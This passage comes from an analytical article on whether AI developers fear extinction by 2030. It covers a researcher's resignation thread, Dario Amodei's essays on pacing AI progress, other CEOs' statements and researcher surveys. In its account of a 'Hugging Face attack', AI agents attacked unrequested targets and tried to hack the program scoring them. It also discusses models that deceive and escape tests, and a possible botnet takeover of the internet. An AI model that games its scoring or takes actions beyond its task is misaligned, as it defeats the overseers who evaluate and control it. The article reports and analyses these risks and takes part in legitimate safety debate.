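These shares are rough. The headcounts presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't build AI, so the share among researchers is probably higher. More people also signed later. Employees who didn't sign may have disliked the wording, been on holiday, or wanted to avoid annoying a manager. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who signed, was glad that this was "consensus across labs." That overstates 4% support, though it is closer to the truth for the most senior people, who signed at a much higher rate.

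Anthropic's lead in the table matches Coxon's description of the two companies he knew. The letter was about something else, so the order doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff are more afraid of extinction, but his account would have been harder to believe if OpenAI had come first.

### How much the agreement proves

The replies nearly settle the weak reading of Coxon's claim, that some people building AI think it could kill everyone. Several people, at least one of them fairly senior, said so under their own names while still working at the companies. Only the 2030 deadline is not quite supported.

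The replies are much weaker evidence for the strong reading, which is that most researchers and leaders put the risk at 1% or more by the end of 2029. If just 1% of the staff in Trask's count feared extinction, that would be about 260 people, easily enough to supply every reply described above. The thread might have drawn much the same handful of posts if 60% feared it, so the replies can't show whether the fear is rare or common.

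The people who replied were also self-selected, and many of them work on safety. Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Steele all do, and Turner did. People often go into safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, so their fear is not surprising. They have also thought about the problem longer than most of their colleagues, which is a reason to listen to them about the danger, but it doesn't make them typical of the people building AI.

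Their reports about their colleagues are more useful for the strong reading, because each describes more people than could have joined the thread. Marks wrote about AI developers in general, Wang about her peers and Turner about "many researchers." But people tend to know colleagues like themselves, and the people a safety researcher talks to at work are probably more pessimistic than other employees.

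A survey would avoid most of these problems, but there appears to be no public survey that asks staff at these companies for the odds of extinction, let alone the odds by 2030. Surveys of AI researchers in general cover a different population. The closest substitute may be reporting by Axios, whose journalists had talked with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned." That is a wider sample than a few posts on X, and the conversations began before Coxon's thread. But people who are willing to talk to reporters may not be typical of staff, and the description doesn't show how likely they think extinction is.

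### Two explanations for the wave of agreement

One explanation for why so many people spoke up in the same two days is a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought once it becomes less risky to say it.

What people say in public can change greatly while their private opinions stay the same. In a group of ten researchers who all privately fear extinction, the first might speak regardless, the second once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten would then end up speaking. But if the second researcher were slightly more timid and waited for two others, only the first would speak.

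The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein that Lichtenberg applies to the episode. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, others hear it more often, and belief spreads without any new evidence. In a related process, the information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what looks like a consensus. Lichtenberg points out that a claim that sets off an availability cascade can be true. The claim's popularity doesn't show whether it is.

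The two explanations predict different answers to an anonymous survey. In a preference cascade, staff would give about the same odds of extinction on 7 September as on 10 September, and only their public statements would change. In an availability cascade, their private odds would rise after the thread and perhaps fall again as news coverage faded. Testing this would require surveys shortly before and after the thread, because events such as the Hugging Face attack gave people good reasons to worry more over the summer. Without a survey from before the thread, it's too late to run this test properly.

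Indirect evidence suggests that the staff who replied weren't just caught up in the excitement. Gao had written about survival in July, and Turner had worked on the problem professionally. Hubinger answered within an hour and a half, so repetition had little time to change his mind. Wolfe was replying to Hubinger's post, which gave a figure of 10%, but he declined to give a figure himself, as someone copying the crowd would not have done. Wang and Thomas are less clear cases because they posted about 16 and 21 hours after Coxon, when his thread was already famous.

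But in a preference cascade, people reveal views they had been hiding, and some of these people hadn't hidden much. Axios notes that influential figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. For them, the main change in September may have been a larger audience.

An availability cascade better explains what happened among the public, because most people who saw the thread had no private knowledge of AI research to reveal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that attention to AI risk surged, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' chief executives increased it further. Someone who read Hubinger's 10% in a dozen headlines that week might reasonably have felt that the evidence was piling up, even though all the headlines reported the same man's estimate.

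## What had Dario Amodei said about the danger and the dates?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, has given odds of an AI disaster since 2023, and he has forecast the arrival of very powerful AI for nearly as long. But he gave no deadlines with those odds, and they covered a much broader range of disasters than extinction.

### His odds of disaster

In October 2023, Amodei told the podcast host Logan Bartlett that there was a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation. The estimate covered several dangers, including AI models going wrong by themselves, people or governments misusing them, and societies failing to cope with the change. Both extinction and a war that killed a tenth of humanity would count. He pointed out that this left a 75% to 90% chance of things going fine.

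Two years later he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." That is the top of his earlier range, so he may have become more worried, but the two figures aren't quite comparable because he had also changed his description of the disaster.

Amodei's 25% covers a wider range of outcomes than the 10% that Evan Hubinger, his head of alignment science, gave as a minimum. Hubinger's figure was for AI killing all humans within ten years, whereas Amodei's also includes milder disasters and has no time limit. Amodei's higher number therefore doesn't mean he is more frightened. He could put the chance of extinction at 3% without contradicting anything he told Axios.

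Since then he has objected to treating the risk as a single number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster." He thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that they can make it "very small" with the right choices.

Amodei's 25% estimate is compatible with his view that good choices would make the risk small. Suppose, with invented odds, that the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or carelessly, and that the risk of disaster is 5% in the careful case and 45% in the careless one. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%. The estimate therefore depends on how likely the good choices are, and Amodei hasn't given a number for that.

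### His dates for powerful AI

In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that most people would need to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, and the forecast partly came true. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people trying to make such weapons. However, Anthropic had not confirmed that the model could give this help, and Amodei had not predicted that an attack would happen.

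Amodei's best-known dates are for what he calls "powerful AI," which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks, and could run as millions of copies at once. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no latest date.

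Amodei made a bolder prediction in February 2025, in a statement that Anthropic published about the AI summit in Paris. He expected AI comparable to a country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. He also warned that AI models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals "even when trained in a seemingly innocuous manner," but he gave no odds that such behavior in powerful AI would lead to catastrophe.

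Amodei made the most testable forecast the next month, at an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that models were "writing most of the code at major AI companies." That is less than "essentially all," even at companies that presumably use AI for coding more than almost anyone. Judging by his own account, he was right about the direction but too early about the date. This is a reason to treat his other dates as a bit early, but one miss by a few months isn't a reason to ignore them.

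Amodei's forecast of powerful AI hasn't failed yet, because it runs until 2030. He doesn't seem to think powerful AI has fully arrived, since in September 2026 he was still writing about the time left before models reach "critical levels of capability."

### The warnings of January and June 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay about the risks of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and cleverly. Civilisation-level damage is a broad category, like his earlier phrases. It would include a world in which most people were still alive but AI had helped one government to rule everybody else permanently.

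Amodei did discuss extinction, though. He described an AI that takes moral ideas from its training to an extreme and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals. He offered this as one of many strange ways training could go wrong, and he gave no odds or date for it.

Amodei also thought powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might be considerably further off. He gave the same one to two years for when AI could build its own successor without human help, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. Coxon gave nearly the same dates for recursive self-improvement, 2027 or 2028, eight months after Amodei, his chief executive, published these estimates.

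Amodei disagrees with the most pessimistic researchers about why AI might turn on people. They argue that an AI trained hard enough to achieve goals will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei replied that this assumes an AI will pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, while real models pick up a messier, more human-like mixture of motives from their training data. He thinks a takeover is a real risk but rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable, or even probable. Some critics answered that they had argued for single-mindedness, not assumed it. Who is right depends on whether today's fairly messy models are a good guide to much more capable ones.

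Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June, Anthropic warned publicly about recursive self-improvement. The company also turned some of the essay's remedies into a policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require developers to test their models, publish regular reports on the risks and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

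These rules would help outsiders find out how dangerous a model is, but a company could test, report and hire an evaluator while improving its models as fast as it liked. By September, Amodei had decided that these rules weren't enough.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. In it, he writes that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He says two things had convinced him over the previous few months.

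One was the speed of AI progress. Since roughly the summer, he writes, AI had been advancing "drastically faster," mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He says this recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, so companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all." In January he had estimated that fully automatic self-improvement was one to two years away.

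The other was the Hugging Face attack. The damage was small, and Amodei was more worried by how the AI agents behaved. They attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to hack the program that scored their performance. He argues that a more capable group of agents with the same motives could have caused a catastrophe.

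He then gives his most specific dated warning. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a group of agents like this could seize control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thinks it would keep growing as AI became more powerful, unless developers added the necessary guardrails. He doesn't forecast whether or when the damage would extend to killing everyone.

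Amodei's case for slowing down depends on how the extra time is used. He thinks the pause that some people called for in 2023 made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how those habits arise and how to remove them. He believes that an extra "year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

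This is a reasonable argument, but it could justify waiting at almost any point. Next year's models will presumably tell us more about superintelligence than this year's, just as this year's tell us more than those of 2023. At some point the danger of building a more informative model exceeds the value of studying it. Amodei thinks we have reached that point, or are close enough to start slowing down. His evidence is mostly the Hugging Face attack, which is at least the right kind of evidence, because it showed bad motives in a system too weak to do much with them.

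He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models, as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
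2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The only step Anthropic took alone doesn't slow anything down. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but the plan sets no speed limit until companies or governments agree on one. Evaluators are still useful because competitors won't trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it.

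Amodei went further in his second essay, in November, which outlines federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

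### What he disagreed with Coxon about

The day after the September essay appeared, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. That sentence doesn't specify their disagreements, but Amodei's essays show some of them.

Amodei disagrees with Coxon about stopping AI development. Coxon had written that a solution "may require" a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it's possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

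Coxon and Amodei also disagree about Anthropic's conduct. Coxon wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Amodei concedes "many mistakes" but thinks the company's record validates its strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top." The idea is that Anthropic shows careful practices can succeed commercially, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. That comes close to denying Coxon's fourth post, which describes Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first."

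The denial isn't very convincing. Amodei admits in the same essay that the strategy works better if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His first reason for not pausing is that somebody worse might get there first. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence *in order to* race to the top, and that other companies copy both races. He also complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptably small.

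Coxon and Amodei may disagree less about the size of the danger. Coxon's 10% chance of extinction applied if the companies don't get things in check, and Amodei thinks the risk depends on whether they do. Amodei also sounded rather like Coxon on candour. Coxon had accused executives of toning down their fears for the press, and Amodei said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview from the same day as CNN's, that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He may or may not have been including his own company.

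### Pacing compared with a temporary ban

paddo thinks Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and "prescribed the opposite." That's too strong. Coxon's sixth post also mentioned "pacing agreements" between American companies, and Amodei's second step is essentially an agreement of that kind. Coxon told TIME that, at minimum, he wanted the leading companies not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November speed limit is aimed at the same thing. Coxon's ban is what he thought might be necessary if that failed, or if it couldn't prevent a global race.

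A ban and a slowdown can even delay models by the same amount of time. Suppose alignment needs three more years of research, but models will reach a critical level in two. Companies could stop improving their models for a year and then resume at the same pace, or they could spread two years of progress over three. Either way, the models would reach the critical level after three years.

A slowdown lets researchers study steadily better models, and companies have less reason to break the agreement because they can keep selling improved products. But someone has to define the speed of progress and measure it continuously. A ban would also need a definition, since companies can improve a model in many small ways. However, a large new training run would obviously violate a ban, while the same run might be allowed under a slowdown. A ban also leaves more room for error. If alignment turns out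 to need five years, a schedule that spreads progress over three will produce dangerous models two years too early unless someone notices and slows progress further.

Coxon didn't say who would impose his ban or how anyone would check compliance. Amodei proposes evaluators to check compliance, but his answer to who would impose limits is weaker. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should police itself, particularly on the advice of a man whose company is winning. Coxon similarly complained that a private company shouldn't launch such a gamble. Amodei did write in September that society "must have a say," and his November proposals would put the limits into law. paddo is therefore a little unfair to describe the September plan as Anthropic unilaterally deciding its own pace, because the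 limits were always supposed to come from coordination.

China is the hardest part of either plan. If American companies led by one year (an invented number), they could slow down alone by six months and still be ahead, but stopping alone for two years would put them a year behind. The "year or two" that Amodei wants might also use up such a lead, which helps explain why, in an essay about slowing down, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. These measures would give America more time to go slowly, but they also make the third step harder, since Amodei is asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry reacted with hostility.

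*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a global freeze that included China and that others could verify. He still opposed the United States delaying alone. This was slightly more favourable to a pause than his position in November, when he had called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. A freeze that included China would address his worry about authoritarian states, but the world would still have to wait for AI's benefits. Perhaps he had come to think the wait was worthwhile, or perhaps he thought nobody could meet the condition. Either way, he and Coxon now disagreed more about whether America should wait for China before trying a ban than about whether a ban could ever be right.

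### Did he ever join the odds to a date?

A reader who knows that Amodei sees a 25% chance of disaster and expects powerful AI by 2030 could easily conclude that he sees a 25% chance of disaster by 2030. His main statements show why that doesn't follow:

| When | What he thought could happen | How likely | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI helps many more people mount biological attacks | No number | 2025 to 2026 |
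| October 2023 | Catastrophe for human civilisation | 10% to 25% | No date |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI arrives | No number | 2026 at the earliest |
| February 2025 | Powerful AI arrives | "Almost certainly" | 2030 at the latest |
| 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No date |
| January 2026 | AI builds its successor by itself | No number | 2027 to early 2028, perhaps later |
| September 2026 | AI agents are able to take over the internet | No number | March to September 2027 |

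The only row with both a likelihood and a deadline is about AI arriving, not about anyone dying.

Amodei came closest to linking the danger to a date in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027, and judged that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But this was a thought experiment, he gave no odds that the AIs the country represented would choose to take over, and people could survive a takeover.

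We can still roughly work out what Amodei would have to believe to fit the strong reading of Coxon's claim, which is that the builders see at least a 1% chance of extinction by the end of 2029. Suppose he sees an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives by then, a cautious version of his "almost certainly no later than 2030," and that his 25% is the chance of things going really badly once it has arrived. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that it arrives by then and things go really badly. He would reach 1% if at least one in twenty of those bad outcomes killed everyone before 2030.

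That condition is easy to meet. If a quarter of the bad outcomes were extinction and half of those happened by 2030, the risk would be 20% × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5%. But if only a tenth were extinction and a fifth of those happened by 2030, it would be 0.4%. Amodei's published views are compatible with both figures. He could settle the matter by giving his own estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030.

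## What had the heads of the other AI companies said?

Several heads of AI companies had signed a public warning about extinction more than three years before Coxon's thread, but they didn't say how likely it was or when it might happen. In the statements covered here, only Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia gave a probability of extinction by 2030, which he put at zero.

### The 2023 statement

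On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed it.

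The signatories included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind; Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis; and Dario Amodei. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of the start-up Inflection AI and has since moved to Microsoft. Many of their senior colleagues also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer at the time, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Many of the most powerful people building AI had therefore already signed their names to the view Coxon attributed to AI's builders, that it could kill everyone.

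The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A list of names shows people who privately fear extinction that they aren't alone. Fewer people will sign a more detailed statement, so the organisers gained names by leaving out points of disagreement.

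The sentence therefore fits a very wide range of estimates. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, the same as a 1-in-10 chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million. Someone who believed both numbers could reasonably rank the two risks together and sign, and so could someone who thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also signed, and her comment to Fortune three years later that the risk was "not zero" added little to the sentence.

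The 2023 signatures of Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman are good evidence that they considered extinction a serious possibility at the time, but not of what they thought in 2026, after three years of rapid progress, or of whether they agreed with Coxon about 2030. Suleyman's signature also doesn't show Microsoft's position, since he didn't work there yet.

Leaders from Meta had not signed when the statement came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, may have thought the fear was silly, disliked the wording, or had legal advice against signing, so his missing signature is weak evidence about what he believed. It is even weaker evidence about Meta's researchers, because Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the July 2026 letter asking for a way to slow AI down.

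### Sam Altman

Altman has given dates for powerful AI much more readily than odds of disaster. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he'd be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do," as Fortune (2025) reported. He presumably meant more than machines that beat us at narrow tasks, as calculators do, since he also said that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was. According to a June 2026 Fortune headline, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his rivals expected it even sooner.

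If Altman is right, the first condition for Coxon's scenario, superintelligence before the deadline, may well be met. He has said much less about the next two, that people lose control of it and that everyone then dies. "No one knows what happens next," he told the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). A year later he said that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, but he didn't rule it out and declined to give a number, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). His answer is consistent with a risk as high as 40% or as low as one in a million.

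Sam Altman began to sound more worried before Coxon resigned. In August, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), he told TIME that OpenAI was slowing down because safety mattered more than momentum, and he admitted that the company had made "some missteps." On 3 September he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody." Four days later he was cheerful again, telling Axios that anyone who wanted a company now had "genius-level employees in every area of expertise." The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* contrasts the two interviews, but they don't really conflict, because a model good enough to staff a small company could also be good enough to frighten its makers.

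The thread appeared the next day. That Friday, 11 September, Altman gave an hour-long interview to Fortune's editor-in-chief. He told her that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would stand up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development altogether (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). He also said that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public until 2027, because this was a bad time to do it "given everything happening with safety".

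*OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that Altman considered even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Only that last word is a quotation, and the rest is Reuters's paraphrase. Altman did not say he thinks the risk is 10%. When asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction, he replied that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate. The paraphrase also combines Evan Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's end-of-decade date, as Chen's headline had.

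Altman's two answers are hard to reconcile. If a 10% risk is unacceptable and he is still building AI, he must think the risk is below 10%, which is itself a rough estimate. If he meant "no gamble" literally, he should have stopped in July, when he said the worst case was unlikely but possible. The most charitable interpretation is that he thinks, like Amodei, that the risk depends on what the companies do next, and that he can keep it acceptably small. But then his promise to stop depends on somebody noticing when the risk has become too large, which is difficult if nobody can estimate it.

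He explained his fears more fully in a post on X. In one bad outcome, humans lose control of AI, which he again called "unacceptable". In the other, one person, company or country uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) describes an August interview in which he raised this second worry, before Coxon's statement.

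Neither of the two dangers is the same as extinction, and reducing one increases the other. If only a handful of people control the most powerful AI, it's easier to supervise, but they may end up ruling everyone else. Giving it to everybody prevents anyone from dominating, but somebody will lose control of theirs. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman wrote of a "narrow middle path" between the two.

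Altman proposed something close to Coxon's "pacing agreements." Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that he said the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and that he hinted at a pact between companies. Shontell describes the pact's purpose as slowing down while safety work catches up with what the models can do.

Altman's tone changed over the summer from reassurance to alarm, and he gave a vague reason for the change. He didn't put a number on the risk in any of these statements, so his estimate of it may not have changed.

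### Elon Musk

Elon Musk controls the AI developer xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and journalists often quote his odds of an AI catastrophe. Shontell writes that his p(doom) has "hovered between 10% and 20%," and Axios says he has put the risk "as high as 20%." Neither says on what occasion he gave these figures, by when he thinks doom might happen or how he defines it, so it's hard to know what the figures mean.

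The missing deadline matters a lot. If the danger is the same every year and the period starts in September 2026, Musk's range works out as follows:

| If his 10% to 20% covers | Risk by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Ten years | 3.4% to 7.1% |
| Thirty years | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| A hundred years | 0.3% to 0.7% |

The first two rows would put him above the 1% line in the strong reading of Coxon's claim, and the last would put him below it. All three also depend on him using "doom" to mean everyone dying.

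Musk changed his mind about Anthropic more visibly than about the danger of AI. He had called its model Claude "misanthropic" and "evil." In July 2026 he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," explaining that no other company had released a model as good, NDTV reports. He was praising Anthropic's engineering and did not address whether it is safe.

By mid-September Musk was also calling for AI development to slow down, according to Scribner. In November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), he mocked Anthropic over the possibility that it would create the superintelligence it fears. Coxon had made nearly the same complaint in his fourth post, without the sarcasm. But Anthropic had just agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, making it SpaceX's biggest customer, so it may develop any such superintelligence on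 Musk's computers.

### Jensen Huang

Huang doesn't run a frontier AI company, but he sells chips to "the people building AI." In an excerpt from a CBS News interview, released on 18 September, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. He also said there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, a remark that Revell (2026) also reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*.

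Huang explained his view five days later, when the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20%. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said. He said such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college because they think AI will take their jobs. He also called the track record of AI doomers "literally horrible."

Huang has a point about the science, since Hinton himself told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Reports also differ on which outcome Hinton's range describes. Scribner calls it the chance of societal collapse, while an earlier Axios article gives the same range for human extinction.

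But if nobody has the evidence to support 10%, nobody has it for 0% either, and 0% is harder to defend. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, a person multiplies their starting odds by the strength of the new evidence. Someone who starts at one in a million and then sees evidence a thousand times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one should move to about one in a thousand. Someone who starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Huang probably just meant that the chance was too small to bother with. That's a respectable view, but he would need to support it with more than the point that the other side is guessing.

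The complaint about track records is weaker than it sounds, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction that everyone will die. It makes more sense to check the smaller predictions that came with it, such as that models would learn to deceive people or escape from test environments. Some of those have come true.

Huang and Altman agree that nobody knows how to calculate the odds. Given that uncertainty, Altman wants the industry to slow down until safety research catches up, while Huang told CBS that it should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. They disagree about who should have to prove their case. Altman is at least talking as if AI companies should have to show that AI is safe, as a drugmaker would if a new drug had an unknown chance of killing its users. Huang wants the people raising the alarm to produce evidence first.

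Huang had been more cautious shortly before. When Donald Trump telephoned him on stage at a technology conference to call fear of AI a hoax, Huang didn't repeat the word. According to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, he also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina sees the CBS interview as a hardening of Huang's position but doesn't report a reason for it.

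Huang also told CBS that the industry would never ship products before they were ready. He isn't contradicting himself, because a company can go fast and still hold a model back until it has finished testing it. But his assurance doesn't answer Coxon, who describes a danger that begins inside the company. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a careful decision about when to ship them would have come too late to prevent the attack.

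### The statements side by side

The table includes one row for Amodei's best-known figure. A dash means the statement doesn't cover the point. Zuckerberg has no row because declining to sign someone else's statement doesn't count as making one.

| Person | Date | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Timeline for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman | May 2023 | — | Extinction | — | — |
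| Altman | September 2025 | — | — | — | Models that do things humans cannot, by 2030 |
| Altman | July 2026 | "Probably won't" happen | AI kills everyone | — | — |
| Altman | September 2026 | No estimate, but 10% would be "unacceptable" | Extinction | End of the decade | — |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | — | Almost certainly by 2030 |
| Musk | Reported in September 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Doom," not defined | — | — |
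| Huang | September 2026 | 0% | End of the world | 2030 | — |

Five of these seven men named extinction, all of them by signing the 2023 statement. Three gave a number: Amodei, Musk and Huang. Only Huang tied his to 2030. (The counts cover the statements in the table, not everything the seven have ever said.)

None of the five who named extinction gave a probability for it here, and neither of the two who gave substantial odds said how much of the risk falls before 2030. Coxon combined a danger the leaders had acknowledged in 2023 with a date they mostly use for the arrival of powerful AI. They might well accept the combination if asked. Altman came closest to being asked, and he answered that 10% would be too high.

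## How widely do AI researchers share the fear?

AI researchers who answer surveys typically put the chance that AI causes something like human extinction at 5% to 10%. But those questions cover the next hundred years or have no deadline. Forecasters who considered 2030 gave much lower odds, even for a disaster that killed only a tenth of humanity.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted people who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, 15% of those reached. Each participant answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply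 than human workers.

| What might happen | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" in the long run (e.g. human extinction) | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

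The first three questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." That might include a world where machines permanently ruled over billions of living people. The chance that everyone dies can't be higher than these figures, and many respondents presumably thought it was lower.

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the 65% answer pulls the mean up to 16.2%, the same as in the table's first row. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, though the answers vary too widely for any single figure to represent them well. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the first question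 and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%.

Between 38% and 51% of survey respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

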